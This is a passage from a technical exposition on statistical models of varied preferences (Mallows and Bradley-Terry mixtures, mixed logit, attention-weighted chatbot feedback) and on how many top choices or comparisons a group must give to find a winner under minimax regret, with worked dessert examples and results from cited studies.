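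Ding and colleagues estimate the types with methods developed for finding topics in documents. They treat each person as a document, the person's answers as words, and the types as topics. The method works only if each type has a telltale answer, common in that type and rare in all the others. The answers that tend to accompany a telltale answer help to reveal the type's ranking.

Ding and colleagues prove that random types almost always have telltale answers when there are far more items than types. A large φ makes these answers scarcer. They generated random sets of ten types with 100 items and counted an answer as telltale if it was at most 5% as likely under every other type. All ten types had a telltale answer in 93% of the sets when φ = 0, but in only 43% when φ = 0.5. In a separate simulation, the errors in the estimated rankings shrank to zero as the number of people grew when φ was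 at most 0.2, but a small error remained when φ = 0.5.

The model predicted new comparisons in film-rating data better than a version in which each type is a single fixed ranking. Ding and colleagues didn't test it against an ordinary Mallows mixture, so the result doesn't show that people blend types.

### A personal score for every item

A *low-rank* model gives each person their own utility for each item. Person a chooses i over j with probability

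1 / (1 + e^(−(uₐᵢ − uₐⱼ))),

where uₐᵢ is person a's utility for item i. These utilities form a table with n rows and m columns, far too many numbers to estimate separately from a few answers each. The model therefore assumes that a few patterns, combined in different amounts, account for nearly all of the table. A Bradley-Terry mixture is the special case in which the table has only K different rows.

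In *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) assume that each person's utilities depend smoothly on a few hidden features of the items. They first estimate the choice probabilities, using a penalty that favours tables of probabilities built from a few shared patterns, and then convert the probabilities to utilities. Because people share these patterns, the number of comparisons needed from each person hardly grows with the number of items, m, if the number of people grows like m². Estimating each person's utilities separately would require a number at least proportional to m.

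Fan and colleagues also correct the bias that the penalty introduces, which lets them put confidence intervals on the rankings. They tested this on 780 users and 40 videos from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, treating viewing times as the true utilities and simulating about 390 comparisons per user. For the ten videos they report, the 95% intervals averaged about three places wide for the population's average ranking and about seven for one randomly chosen user. For that user, one video's interval ran from 2nd to 20th place, and another's ran from 34th to 38th, missing its true rank of 33rd. So even hundreds of comparisons per person can leave individual rankings quite uncertain.

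### Continuous random tastes

Economists often describe items by their attributes and let people differ in how much they care about each one. For the cocktails in Courcoux and Séménou's study, a person might have one coefficient for mango juice and another for lemon. In the *mixed logit* model, these coefficients β follow a continuous distribution f across the population. The probability of one person's answers v is then

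P(v) = ∫ P(v | β) f(β) dβ,

with an integral in place of the sum over types. *MixDPO* (2026) cites a theorem by McFadden and Train that mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the item with the highest utility and utilities vary at random. In practice, the analyst has to choose a form for f, and a single bell curve can't describe two opposed camps.

*Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) fitted both kinds of mixture to data on how 373 people travelled and on which vaccines 2,147 people said they would choose. It used three types, a number chosen by BIC. The table shows the average log-likelihood over five splits of the data.

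| Model | Travel, parameters | Travel, log-likelihood | Vaccines, parameters | Vaccines, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same tastes | 14 | −3,236 | 14 | −11,059 |
| Three types | 44 | −2,552 | 39 | −9,780 |
| Continuous tastes | 22 | −2,251 | 25 | −9,584 |

The continuous model fits both data sets better than the three-type model, with far fewer parameters. The three-type model still fits much better than one in which everyone is the same, so an analyst who made only that comparison could conclude too readily that the population divides into three types. These data were choices among up to six options, not pairwise comparisons, but the same mistake is possible in any survey where the analyst compares K types only with one type.

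### Same tastes, different attention

Some groups differ in how carefully they answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who see two responses to their question and pick one. The responses come from two different language models, A and B. If attentive users choose A's response with probability q, a user with attention level η between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

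½ + η (q − ½).

At η = 0, the user chooses each option with probability 1/2. A mixture model that ignores attention could represent users who differ in attention as one type that prefers A and another that is nearly indifferent.

Cai and Li estimate the attention levels with EM. In the two-group version, each user's group is hidden, and the parameters are the groups' attention levels and sizes. Suppose q = 0.74, 80% of users are attentive, with a level of 0.98, and the rest are casual, with a level of 0.2. Attentive users then pick A 73.5% of the time and casual users 54.8%.

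| Times a user picks A, out of 50 | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 37 | 99.5% |
| 32 | 76% |
| 27 | 5% |

The method needs outside information about q, because attentive users with q = 0.6 choose A 60% of the time, and so do users with η = 0.2 and q = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that q is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert answers. With 50 answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Under this assumption, they prove that EM finds the true levels as the numbers of users and answers per user grow, without the usual risk of getting stuck at a local optimum.

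The two models must also differ in quality. In tests with simulated users, Cai and Li trained a language model once on all the answers and once on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. When q was 0.98, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 58% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, so that q was 0.5, filtering made no difference.

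Assuming the same q for everyone also rules out differences in taste. If A writes long, thorough responses and B writes short ones, a careful user who likes brevity will often choose B. The method would classify that user as careless and discard their answers.

### Why use types anyway?

Types can be useful even if the population has no natural divisions. Five Bradley-Terry types for 100 items take 499 parameters, while a normal distribution of utilities for the same items takes 5,049 if it allows every pair of utilities to be correlated. Bayes' rule also gives a quick way to place a new person among the types. *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) argues that types are more intuitive than continuous coefficients, and a caterer can plan menus for three types more easily than for a continuous range of tastes.

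The drawback of describing a population by types is that people start to treat the types as real groups. Zuccato and colleagues found that their two groups of film viewers had average ages of 32 and 26, and that 30% of the older group were women, compared with 12% of the younger. These differences make the groups easy to describe, but if taste in films changed gradually with age, cutting the population in two would also produce an older group and a younger one. People just either side of the cut would then have more in common with each other than with many members of their own group.

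### Which checks help?

The simplest check is to rerun the fit from other starting points. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) discusses two ways of writing the same model with types, which must have the same maximum likelihood. If the two fits reach different likelihoods, at least one has stopped at a local optimum, which is common in these models. Analysts should also fit separate halves of the population and see whether the same types appear. They shouldn't name types that change between runs or between halves.

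Types can be artificial even if they reappear in every large sample, as the 79% and 21% types would for the evenly spread diners. Changing the number of answers per person is more revealing. If each diner gave five answers instead of three, two real types would remain two, but the estimate for the evenly spread diners would change from two types to three.

Predictions for new people can also distinguish the explanations, especially if the analyst gives each model some of a person's answers and uses it to predict the rest. If preferences are evenly spread across the population, a diner who has chosen the pie ten times out of ten will choose it again with probability 92%. The two-type model fitted to three answers per diner gives only 79%, because neither type chooses the pie more often than that.

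A mixture that fits well can still be bad at predicting a single choice by someone new. On the travel data, Hess and van Cranenburgh found that the continuous mixture gave new people's actual choices an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the model with no differences in taste. More than 90% of each mixture's improvement in fit came from accounting for the similarity among each person's choices, which doesn't help with someone whose other choices are unknown. Habit can also make a person's choices similar, since people who drive to work usually drive home. A mixture then overestimates how much tastes differ. When the forecasts used a person's earlier choices, the mixtures did better than the model with no differences in taste.

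Repeated questions help to tell carelessness from an unusual taste, because a careful user who likes short responses will keep choosing them, while a careless user will contradict themselves. People who are torn between two options also contradict themselves, so a survey needs some easy questions as well. Someone who pays attention 60% of the time and otherwise guesses will pick the better option only 80% of the time, even if the choice is between a fresh pie and a burnt one. A careful person who is torn between two good pies will almost never pick the burnt one. Cai and Li point out that chatbot companies can't readily use either check, because users write their own questions and have no obligation to answer twice.

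## How many top choices should each person be asked for in a single round?

A fitted mixture can simulate a group's preferences before anyone in the group has answered a question, which is useful when n people must choose one of m items and the organisers can contact them only once. Suppose the organisers ask everyone to list their top k items in order. If k is too small, the organisers may not be able to tell which item has the most support. If k is too large, people spend time ranking items that had no chance of winning. In *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models*, Lu and Boutilier (2011) proposed choosing k by testing each value on simulated or past groups.

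### Regret when the lists are short

When n people rank m items, the *Borda score* gives an item m − i points for each person who ranks it in place i, and the item with the most points wins. An item's *regret* is the winner's score minus its own. Regret divided by n is how many places higher people rank the winner than that item, on average.

Short lists leave the exact scores unknown. An item's *maximum regret* is the largest regret that choosing it as the winner could have, across all possible ways to complete everyone's lists. *Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret of any item.

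Suppose ten diners each name their favourite dessert. Five name the pie, three the brownie and two the cheesecake. The table shows how far each dessert could fall behind each of the others.

| Choice | Behind the pie | Behind the brownie | Behind the cheesecake | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie | – | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Brownie | 9 | – | 6 | 9 |
| Cheesecake | 11 | 9 | – | 11 |

The pie is the safest choice, with a minimax regret of 3 points, or 0.3 per diner. In the pie's worst case, its five supporters all rank the brownie second and everyone else ranks the pie last, so the brownie has 13 points and the pie has 10. This is unlikely, since the pie loses in only 47 of the 1,024 ways to complete the ten lists.

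Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, show why maximum regret is easy to compute under Borda scoring. The total is a sum over people, so the worst completion for each person can be found separately. With top-k lists, one person adds the following amount to the rival's lead over the chosen item:

| Items on the person's list | Most that the person can add to the rival's lead |
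|---|---|
| Both | The chosen item's place minus the rival's |
| Only the chosen item, in place i | −(k + 1 − i) |
| Only the rival, in place j | m − j |
| Neither | m − k − 1 |

Adding these amounts over everyone gives that rival's largest possible lead. If the minimax regret is zero, the chosen item wins or ties for first in every completion. In the dessert example, this would have happened if six diners had named the pie and two had named each of the others.

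The minimax choice can also be an item that has no chance of winning. Bentert and Skowron (2020) give an example in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, with five items and a rule that awards 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points. Four people each list a different favourite, and all of them put A second. A gets exactly 4 points and the other four items share 20, so at least one of them always beats A. But A is still the minimax choice, because it could lose by at most 2 points and any other item could lose by 3. Lu and Boutilier see no problem in choosing such a compromise, though a group that must defend its choice as the winner might disagree.

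### Testing each k on whole groups

Asking for the top m − 1 items reveals everything and makes minimax regret zero. Lu and Boutilier look for the smallest k that is nearly as good:

1. Choose the largest acceptable minimax regret, ε, and the acceptable risk, δ, of exceeding it.
2. Draw N *profiles*, each containing the full rankings of n people. The profiles can come from past records or from a fitted model, such as a Mallows mixture sampled by repeated insertion.
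3. For each k, cut every ranking down to its top k items, and count the share of profiles whose minimax regret is at most ε.
4. Take the smallest k for which this share exceeds 1 − δ − ξ, where ξ is an allowance for sampling error.

Each draw is a whole group, because minimax regret depends on how everyone's lists combine. Lu and Boutilier prove a guarantee for this procedure if

N ≥ ln[2(m − 2)/η] / (2ξ²).

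With probability at least 1 − η, the chosen k is then no larger than the smallest k that truly meets the target, and a new group's minimax regret is at most ε with probability above 1 − δ − 2ξ.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For any one k, the error, meaning the gap between the share observed in a random sample and the true probability, reaches ξ with probability at most 2e^(−2ξ²N). Only m − 2 values of k are in doubt, and the formula makes N large enough that these probabilities add up to at most η. If no error reaches ξ, the smallest k that truly meets the target also passes the test, so the procedure never chooses a larger one. Under the same condition, the chosen k has an observed share above 1 − δ − ξ, so its true probability is above 1 − δ − 2ξ.

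The theorem holds for any distribution of preferences, and N doesn't depend on the number of people in the group. However, the profiles must come from the same distribution as the group that will answer. If they come from a fitted mixture, the guarantee covers random error from sampling the profiles but not errors in the mixture.

Lu and Boutilier illustrate the theorem with ten items, 100 profiles and η = 0.05, for which the formula gives ξ = 0.17. They print δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 per person, choose k = 4, and conclude that a new group meets the target with probability above 0.56. The printed δ must be a mistake for 0.1, since 1 − 0.1 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.56. With δ = 0.9, the pass mark would be negative and even k = 1 would pass. The correction also explains their bound of 0.88 for 28,842 profiles, where ξ falls to 0.01. Lu repeats the misprint in his 2015 thesis.

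The formula overstates how many profiles are needed. Longer lists never raise minimax regret, so the share of profiles that pass never falls as k grows. The proof therefore needs accurate estimates for only two values of k: the smallest that meets the target and the largest that falls short of 1 − δ − 2ξ. This replaces 2(m − 2) with 2 in the formula. For ξ = 0.01, about 18,400 profiles are enough, whatever the number of items.

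The allowance ξ can only lower the organisers' chance of meeting their target, because the chosen k may be slightly too small but isn't too large. Organisers who want a true 90% chance need to start with a smaller δ. For instance, δ = 0.08 and ξ = 0.01 give exactly 0.90.

### How many choices were enough?

Lu and Boutilier tested the method with Borda scoring on simulated groups and on two sets of real rankings. For each simulated setting, they drew 100 profiles from a single Mallows model. They also split 5,000 sushi rankings into 50 groups of 100, and complete ballots from the Dublin North constituency in 2002 into 73 groups of 50. Regret in the table is per person, and the last column is the share of all item pairs whose order the lists determine.

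| Groups | Items | Top choices | Result | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, φ = 0.1 or 0.4 | 10 | 1 to 3 | Usually zero or small minimax regret | 20% to 53% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.6 | 10 | 4 | At most 0.6 in 90 of 100 profiles | 67% |
| Mallows, φ = 1 | 10 | 5 to 7 | Reasonably low, depending on the tolerance | 78% to 93% |
| Sushi | 10 | 5 | Usually a certain winner | 78% |
| Dublin North | 12 | 5 | Almost always at most 2 | 68% |
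| Dublin North | 12 | 7 | Almost always at most 0.5 | 85% |

The first few choices help most. In the table, which simulates groups of 100 people, minimax regret for φ = 0.6 falls from 9 when nobody has answered to an average of 0.8 with top-three lists. Reaching zero takes three more choices from everyone.

Lu and Boutilier conclude that a small portion of people's preferences can be enough, which is true for groups with similar tastes. But a person's ranked top five out of ten kinds of sushi is a large portion, since it reveals their preference in more than three quarters of the pairs. Asking for only the top five mainly saves people the effort of ordering the kinds they like least.

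With φ fixed at 0.6, reaching zero minimax regret took lists of 3, 6 and 8 choices for 5, 10 and 20 items. As a share of the items, list length fell from 60% with 5 items to 40% with 20, partly because a fixed φ makes the simulated people agree more as items are added. At φ = 0.6, a person is expected to reverse 30% of the pairs in the reference ranking with 5 items, but only 13% with 20.

The real data sets are too small for the theorem to give a strong guarantee. With 50 profiles of sushi rankings and η = 0.05, ξ is 0.24, so the theorem guarantees only a 0.42 probability that a k chosen with δ = 0.1 meets the target. For Dublin North, the figure is about 0.5. Reducing ξ to 0.01 with groups of 100 people would take nearly three million rankings, and few organisers have that many. This is the main practical reason to fit a preference model, which can generate as many profiles as the theorem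 requires.

The Dublin experiment also used only the 3,662 ballots, out of 43,942, that ranked all twelve candidates. People who rank everyone may have firmer opinions than the other 92%, or different ones, so we can't tell from the experiment how many choices the rest would have needed to list.

### The worst case is rarely the true case

Lu and Boutilier knew everyone's full ranking in these tests, so they could also measure the minimax choice's true regret. With φ = 0.6, asking each person for only their favourite nearly always identified the true winner, although proving it took longer lists. With completely random rankings (φ = 1) and top-two lists, the true regret was below 0.5 per person in 97 of 100 profiles. The minimax choice was almost always the true winner on the sushi data, and it was optimal or close to optimal in most profiles on the Dublin data.

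The gap is large because, in the worst case, everyone who left out the chosen item ranks it last and favours the same rival. Adding people brings minimax regret closer to its average but doesn't remove this problem, because each new list also has an unknown part that can count against the chosen item.

First choices work so well in a single Mallows population because, if φ is below 1, the top item of the reference ranking is more likely than any other to be in first place, in the first two places, and so on. Filmus and Oren prove in *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme* that this item will therefore almost certainly win in a large enough group, under any scoring rule that doesn't give every place the same points. Organisers who know the reference ranking can set k = 0 and ask nothing. If they know only that people follow some Mallows model, k = 1 is enough, because the most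 popular first choice reveals the winner.

Oren, Filmus and Boutilier (2013), in *Efficient Vote Elicitation under Candidate Uncertainty*, calculated how large the group must be for k = 0 to work under Borda scoring. It is enough to have

n ≥ ln m × [8(1 + φ)²(1 − φ)³ + (1 + φ)] / (1 − φ)⁷.

For ten items and φ = 0.7, this comes to about 24,500 people. In their simulations, 400 people were enough for nearly perfect predictions. Predictions get worse when tastes vary more. At φ = 0.9, the top item of the reference ranking was the Borda winner in 92% of groups of 1,000.

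Minimax regret is therefore a cautious basis for choosing k. It suits decisions that the group must be able to justify whatever people's full rankings turn out to be. For lower-stakes decisions, Lu and Boutilier suggest *expected regret*, the average loss over the completions weighted by their probability, but leave it for later work. When ten or a hundred people are ordering lunch together, the worst case seems a poor reason to ask everyone for three more choices.

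### Other scoring rules need different lists

Borda scoring needs long lists because every place matters equally. An item gains one point by moving from 90th to 89th place, the same as by moving from second to first. Rules that give most of their points to the top places need much shorter lists.

Filmus and Oren split an item's score into the part the lists reveal and the part they hide. They compare the variances of the two parts when all rankings are equally likely. If the revealed variance is much less than log m times the hidden variance, no method can reliably identify the winner. If it is much more than (log m)^(4/3) times the hidden variance, a simple method works in large groups. This method gives each listed item its actual points and each unlisted item the average of the remaining points.

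The table applies their formulas to lists of each person's top five choices from 100 items. It also shows how fast they found k must grow with the number of items when there are many people.

| Scoring rule | Points for first, second, third place | Variance hidden by top-five lists of 100 items | List length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 99, 98, 97 | 86% | Proportional to m |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 6% | About log m |
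| Geometric | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.1% | About log log m |

Under Borda, the hidden share is roughly (1 − k/m)³, so it is small only when the list covers a good part of the items. For the harmonic rule, Filmus and Oren proved that lists much shorter than log m fail and lists much longer than (log m)^(4/3) succeed, leaving a narrow range unsettled. They also found that lists of up to m/√(log m) choices aren't reliable for Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an item beats by majority. They suspect that this rule needs lists containing a fixed fraction of the items, as Borda does.

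These results are compatible with Lu and Boutilier's finding that top-two lists usually lead to a small loss even when φ = 1. Lu and Boutilier measure the size of the loss, while Filmus and Oren count any wrong winner as a failure, however small the loss. In a large group with completely random tastes, the leading items have nearly equal scores, so the exact winner is hard to identify, but choosing another leading item loses little.

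Lu also points out that such bounds only describe growth as m and n become large. A restaurant with ten dishes can't use them to decide whether to ask for three choices or four, but it can use the simulation method.

Under *plurality*, where the item with the most first places wins, one choice per person is normally enough. Oren and colleagues consider the case where some items turn out to be unavailable after people have answered, as when a restaurant is full. Each person's vote then goes to their highest-ranked available item, so a list fails only if everything on it is unavailable. If each item is available with probability 1/2, the chance that all of a person's top 20 are unavailable is about one in a million. Among 1,000 people, the chance that anyone's list fails is below 0.1%, so top-20 lists are enough even with thousands of items. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm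 of the number of people, n. This bound is no longer useful when n grows exponentially in the number of items, m. Oren and colleagues prove that about log m choices still suffice when rankings are random, but that some populations require lists covering a fixed fraction of the items.

All these criteria measure an item's value by its place in a ranking. In *Distortion in Voting with Top-T Preferences*, Borodin and colleagues start from people's utilities instead. They derive nearly tight bounds on *distortion* when each person lists only a few favourites. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total utility of the chosen item.

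### What changes when there are several types?

There is less evidence that the method works for mixtures than its description suggests. Lu and Boutilier state that the profiles can come from a learned Mallows mixture, and the theorem covers that case. But their 2011 simulations used only single Mallows models, and they left mixtures to future work. The abstract of Lu's thesis mentions using learned mixtures to design top-k questions, but the relevant chapter reports the same experiments as the 2011 paper and again lists mixtures as future work. Oren and colleagues also left Mallows mixtures to future work.

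The sushi rankings provide some indirect evidence because they come from a varied population, in which Lu and Boutilier had found six types. Even in this population, top-five lists usually guaranteed a winner. A likely reason is that five of the six types put fatty tuna first or second. The types disagree about sea urchin, but that matters little if they largely agree on a winner.

When a group contains opposed types, each person may need to list many more top choices. Suppose there are ten items, and 60% of people share one ranking while the other 40% hold exactly the reverse. If everyone belonged to one type, a single choice from each person would be enough. With both types present, minimax regret changes as follows.

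| Top choices | Minimax regret per person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 |

The minimax choice is the majority's favourite at every k, and it is also the true Borda winner. Longer lists only rule out the possibility that the minority ranks some other item much higher. An organiser who knew about the two types would not need to ask for the longer lists.

In other mixtures, short lists lead to the wrong choice. Add a doughnut to the three desserts, and suppose the population has three types of equal size:

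- pie, doughnut, brownie, cheesecake
- brownie, doughnut, cheesecake, pie
- cheesecake, doughnut, pie, brownie

The doughnut is everyone's second choice and wins with 2 points per person, while each of the others gets 1.33. If people name only their favourite, nobody mentions the doughnut. Minimax regret then selects one of the other three desserts, which scores 0.67 points per person less than the doughnut, no matter how many people take part. With top-two lists, the doughnut is certain to win. Asking only for favourites can't cause this loss in a large single Mallows population with φ below 1, because the most common first choice is also the Borda winner.

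Filmus and Oren show that mixtures can require long lists even under the harmonic rule, which usually needs only short ones. In their example, two items are far ahead of the rest. Half the people rank these two next to each other, fairly near the top and in random order, so the difference in points is tiny. The other half rank one of them in the middle and the other last, also at random. The second group decides the winner, but lists shorter than m/2 contain no information about which of the two its members prefer. So k must grow in proportion to m, even if the organisers know the distribution exactly. The second group doesn't follow a Mallows model, so the example doesn't prove that Mallows mixtures can require lists this long. For the geometric rule, Filmus and Oren prove that lists of length proportional to log m are enough for any known distribution.

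Lu and Boutilier's method uses the preference model to choose k but not to choose the winner. In the doughnut example, a model that included the three types would show that each person who names a favourite also likes the doughnut. The organisers could then give every unlisted item its expected points under the model, given the person's list. Filmus and Oren use this approach in their proof for the geometric rule. It would select the doughnut from first choices alone, but a mistaken model could make it select the wrong dessert. The bound from minimax regret holds whatever the model.

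### Random questions instead of top choices

Bentert and Skowron did test top choices on mixtures, although they compared question formats and didn't use Lu and Boutilier's method to choose k. In one format, people list their top k items. In the other, each person ranks k items that the organisers pick at random. Under Borda scoring, even random pairs give an unbiased estimate. A person who ranks an item in place i prefers it to m − i of the m − 1 others, so

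average Borda score = (m − 1) × (chance that the item wins a random comparison).

Fitting a single Bradley-Terry scale to randomly chosen pairs ranks the items by this same share of wins. The organisers don't need to know anyone's type, or even which answers came from the same person.

Bentert and Skowron ran 500 simulations for each setting, with 50 items and groups of 10 to 1,000 people. The mixtures combined three equally common Mallows types, with random reference rankings and dispersions. They compared the Borda score of the chosen item with the true winner's. For the mixtures, random sets of two or five items did clearly better than top-two or top-five lists, but the lists did better when all rankings were equally likely. With more than a few hundred people, two random items per person were usually enough to find an item with a score close to the winner's.

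A top-two list of 50 items settles 97 of the 1,225 pairs, while a comparison of two random items settles only one. But the lists never show how people feel about most of the items. An item that many people rank fifth looks the same as one they rank last, and adding more people can't correct this. With random pairs, the error comes from chance and shrinks as the group grows. Random pairs are also easier to answer, because nobody has to look through all 50 items to find two favourites.

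Bentert and Skowron's worst-case guarantees also differ between top-k lists and random pairs. With top-k lists from m items, even the best possible method can only guarantee finding an item with about k/m of the winner's Borda score, or roughly a tenth when each person lists five of 50 items. With random pairs, the guarantee holds only with high probability and can require many people. For 21 items, estimating the winner's score to within 1% with 99.9% confidence takes about 72,000 people.

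Asking for top choices remains attractive mainly in small groups. If 50 people each compared one random pair of the twelve Dublin candidates, each candidate would appear in only about eight comparisons, so chance could easily decide the result. Asking each person for seven top choices instead almost always limited the possible loss to half a place.

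## How much can be saved by asking over several rounds?

In the earlier survey of ten diners, five named the pie as their favourite, three the brownie and two the cheesecake. The pie was the safest choice, but it could still finish 3 points behind the brownie. If the organisers can go back to the diners, they can ask just the two who named the cheesecake whether they prefer the pie or the brownie. If both say the pie, it wins or ties however the other eight rank the rest, so the organisers need only two extra answers instead of a second choice from all ten.

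The organisers could choose these two questions only because they had already seen everyone's favourites. A round is a batch of questions that the organisers choose before seeing any of its answers. With more rounds, they can aim their questions better, but they have to wait longer.

### Rounds, information and quality

Lu describes a trade between the number of rounds, the amount of information people give and the quality of the final choice. A *multi-round protocol* has three parts:

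- the kinds of question it allows, such as comparisons or top choices
- a rule that takes all the answers so far and gives each person a next question, or none
- a rule that takes the same answers and either names a winner or calls for another round

The protocol is exact if it always ends with the true winner. Asking everyone for a full ranking is exact and takes one round, but it collects the most information. At the other extreme, the organisers ask one person for one comparison and wait for the answer before choosing the next. Accepting a small minimax regret, the worst-case loss from the previous section, reduces the information needed, the number of rounds or both.

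### Asking about the leader and its closest rival

Lu and Boutilier developed a method for the one-question-at-a-time extreme, which they call the *current solution strategy*. After each answer, a program finds the item with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most. It then looks for the question that could reduce the rival's possible lead the most:

- If a person's preference between the two items is unknown, it considers asking for it.
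- If the person prefers the rival, it looks for a question that could show that fewer items lie between the two.
- If the person prefers the leader, it looks for one that could show that more items lie between them.

In the dessert example, the leader is the pie and the rival is the brownie. In the worst case, the two diners who named the cheesecake each rank the brownie one place above the pie. If one of them says "pie", the brownie's possible lead falls by 2 points. No question to any other diner could reduce it by more than 1, so the program starts with these two. The method assumes the most helpful answer to each question, but if both diners say "brownie", the pie's maximum regret is still 3 and the program has to ask other questions.

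Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy on the sushi rankings and the Dublin North ballots, using Borda scoring. The table shows the average number of answers per person before minimax regret reached zero. "Most informative" questions settle the most pairs, whether or not those pairs affect the winner. For top choices, this means asking everyone for their first choice, then everyone for their second, and so on.

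| Way of choosing questions | Sushi, comparisons | Sushi, top choices | Dublin, comparisons | Dublin, top choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-driven | 11.8 | 3.4 | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| Most informative | 20.6 | 4.2 | 31.8 | 6.9 |
| Random | 20.6 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 8.4 |
| Merge sort of all items | 25 | – | 33 | – |

When people compared pairs, asking the most informative questions did no better than asking random ones, so the saving comes from asking about pairs that matter to the result. The saving is smaller when people give their top choice from several options, because each answer already reveals many comparisons.

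Organisers who accept a small loss can stop much sooner. On the Dublin ballots, 5.8 regret-driven comparisons per person reduced minimax regret to 18% of its starting value, while random comparisons took 24 per person to do the same. With twelve candidates, the remaining regret is still a possible loss of about two places per person.

### Choosing several winners

A caterer who can serve several desserts needs to choose a *slate* of items. The Chamberlin-Courant rule scores a slate by adding up the Borda points each person gives to their favourite item on it. Slates suit populations with opposed types. In the earlier example, 60% of people share one ranking of ten items and 40% hold the reverse. The best single item scores 5.4 points per person, but a slate with each type's favourite scores the maximum of 9.

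In *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Lu and Boutilier extend regret-driven questioning to slates. Finding the slate with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, so they build one greedily, each time adding the item that leaves the smallest maximum regret given those already chosen. They then ask about the last item added and its closest rival, stopping when the last item's maximum regret is zero. This doesn't prove that the whole slate is optimal, but in their tests the greedy slate almost always matched the one from an exact search.

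They drew 20 groups of 100 people from the sushi data and 20 from the complete ballots of another constituency, Dublin West. The table gives approximate numbers of comparisons per person.

| | Sushi, slate of 3 from 10 | Dublin West, slate of 4 from 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-driven, to near-zero regret | 10 | 8 |
| Regret-driven, to zero regret | 20 | 15 |
| Random, to zero regret | 25 | 22 |
| Full sort, Lu and Boutilier's figure | 34 | 29 |
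| Full sort, most that merge sort can need | 25 | 21 |

Lu and Boutilier's figures for a full sort of m items match m log₂ m, rounded up, which overestimates the comparisons needed. Merge sort needs at most 25 comparisons for ten items and 21 for nine. Compared with those maximums, regret-driven questions save 20% on the sushi data and 29% on the ballots if the organisers require zero regret. Stopping at near-zero regret saves about 60%.

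### What waiting costs

Lu illustrates the delay caused by waiting for answers with an example of three people arranging a meeting by email. Alice takes 60 minutes to answer a question, Bob 15 and Carol 30. Asking them one comparison each, in turn, takes 105 minutes and may not settle the meeting time. If the organiser asks all three at once for their favourite time, all the answers arrive within 60 minutes, and in this example everyone names 10 a.m.

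The difference is much greater for large groups. Suppose 100 people choose a kind of sushi, and their reply times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. A round lasts until the slowest person answers, which takes 5.2 hours on average.

- A single round of top-five lists takes about 5 hours and usually guarantees a winner.
- Asking for first choices, then second choices, and so on takes about five rounds, or 26 hours.
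- Regret-driven questioning needs 3.4 top choices per person. Asking for these 340 choices one at a time takes about two weeks.

Compared with the five-round method, the two weeks save each person less than one choice.

Organisers can also ask several people at once, as with the two diners who named the cheesecake. Lu and Boutilier describe two earlier schemes by Kalech and colleagues. In one, everyone names their next favourite each round until the winner is certain. In small groups, this reduced the number of items people ranked by at most 10% to 40%. The other has a fixed number of rounds, and everyone ranks a few of the items with the highest guaranteed scores in each round. This limits the waiting but can't guarantee the quality of the result.

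Counting questions can also be misleading, because some take much longer to answer than others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers ranked New York hotels by their guest rating, price and distance from two landmarks. The average times were roughly

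- 5.33 × l seconds to rank l hotels in full
- 32.25 + 1.38 × k seconds to rank the top k of ten hotels.

Ranking ten hotels took 53 seconds, and comparing two took about 11. Most of that time evidently went on reading about the hotels, since each extra choice from the same ten added only 1.4 seconds. At 11 seconds each, the 11.8 comparisons in the sushi test would take more than two minutes, over twice as long as ranking the ten hotels. This estimate is rough, because people already know what tuna is and would get faster as the same items came up again. Still, with ten familiar items there is little reason to replace one list with a dozen separate questions. Regret-driven comparisons make more sense when there are too many items to read through.

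### Questions that reveal a person's type

Regret-driven questioning treats everything a person hasn't said as unknown, but a fitted mixture can predict much of it. With a mixture, the most useful first question is often one that the types answer differently, even if neither item is likely to win.

Suppose there are ten desserts and two equally common Mallows types with φ = 0.5. Type 1's reference ranking starts with the pie and ends with the sorbet, and type 2's is the reverse. Before a person answers any questions, the model's predictions of their choices are no better than chance for any pair. The table shows how much one answer from that person improves the predictions.

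| Question | Probability of the likelier type | Other pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Fifth or sixth item in type 1's ranking | 67% | 61% |
| Pie or sorbet | 99% | 83% |

Knowing a person's type for certain would raise the accuracy only to 84%, because people of the same type still differ. The pairs that remain hard to predict are mostly desserts ranked next to each other. A second round could therefore ask each group only about the order of its own leading desserts.

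A comparison has only two possible answers, so separating K types takes at least log₂ K comparisons per person, rounded up. In Lu and Boutilier's sushi mixture, a good first question would be "sea urchin or cucumber roll?", because the six types split evenly on it. But the types largely agree on fatty tuna, so the answer would help little in picking one kind of sushi for everyone, and the types may not be worth finding for that purpose.

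Lu suggests using a learned mixture to plan a later round. The organisers can use samplers like AMP to draw full rankings that agree with each person's earlier answers, then try out possible second rounds on these simulated groups, as the one-round method does for different values of k. Lu didn't test this and left the design of optimal multi-round protocols to future work.

### When the model is wrong

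Suppose an old survey of four desserts found two types, whose members all follow their type's ranking exactly:

- pie, brownie, cheesecake, doughnut
- doughnut, cheesecake, brownie, pie

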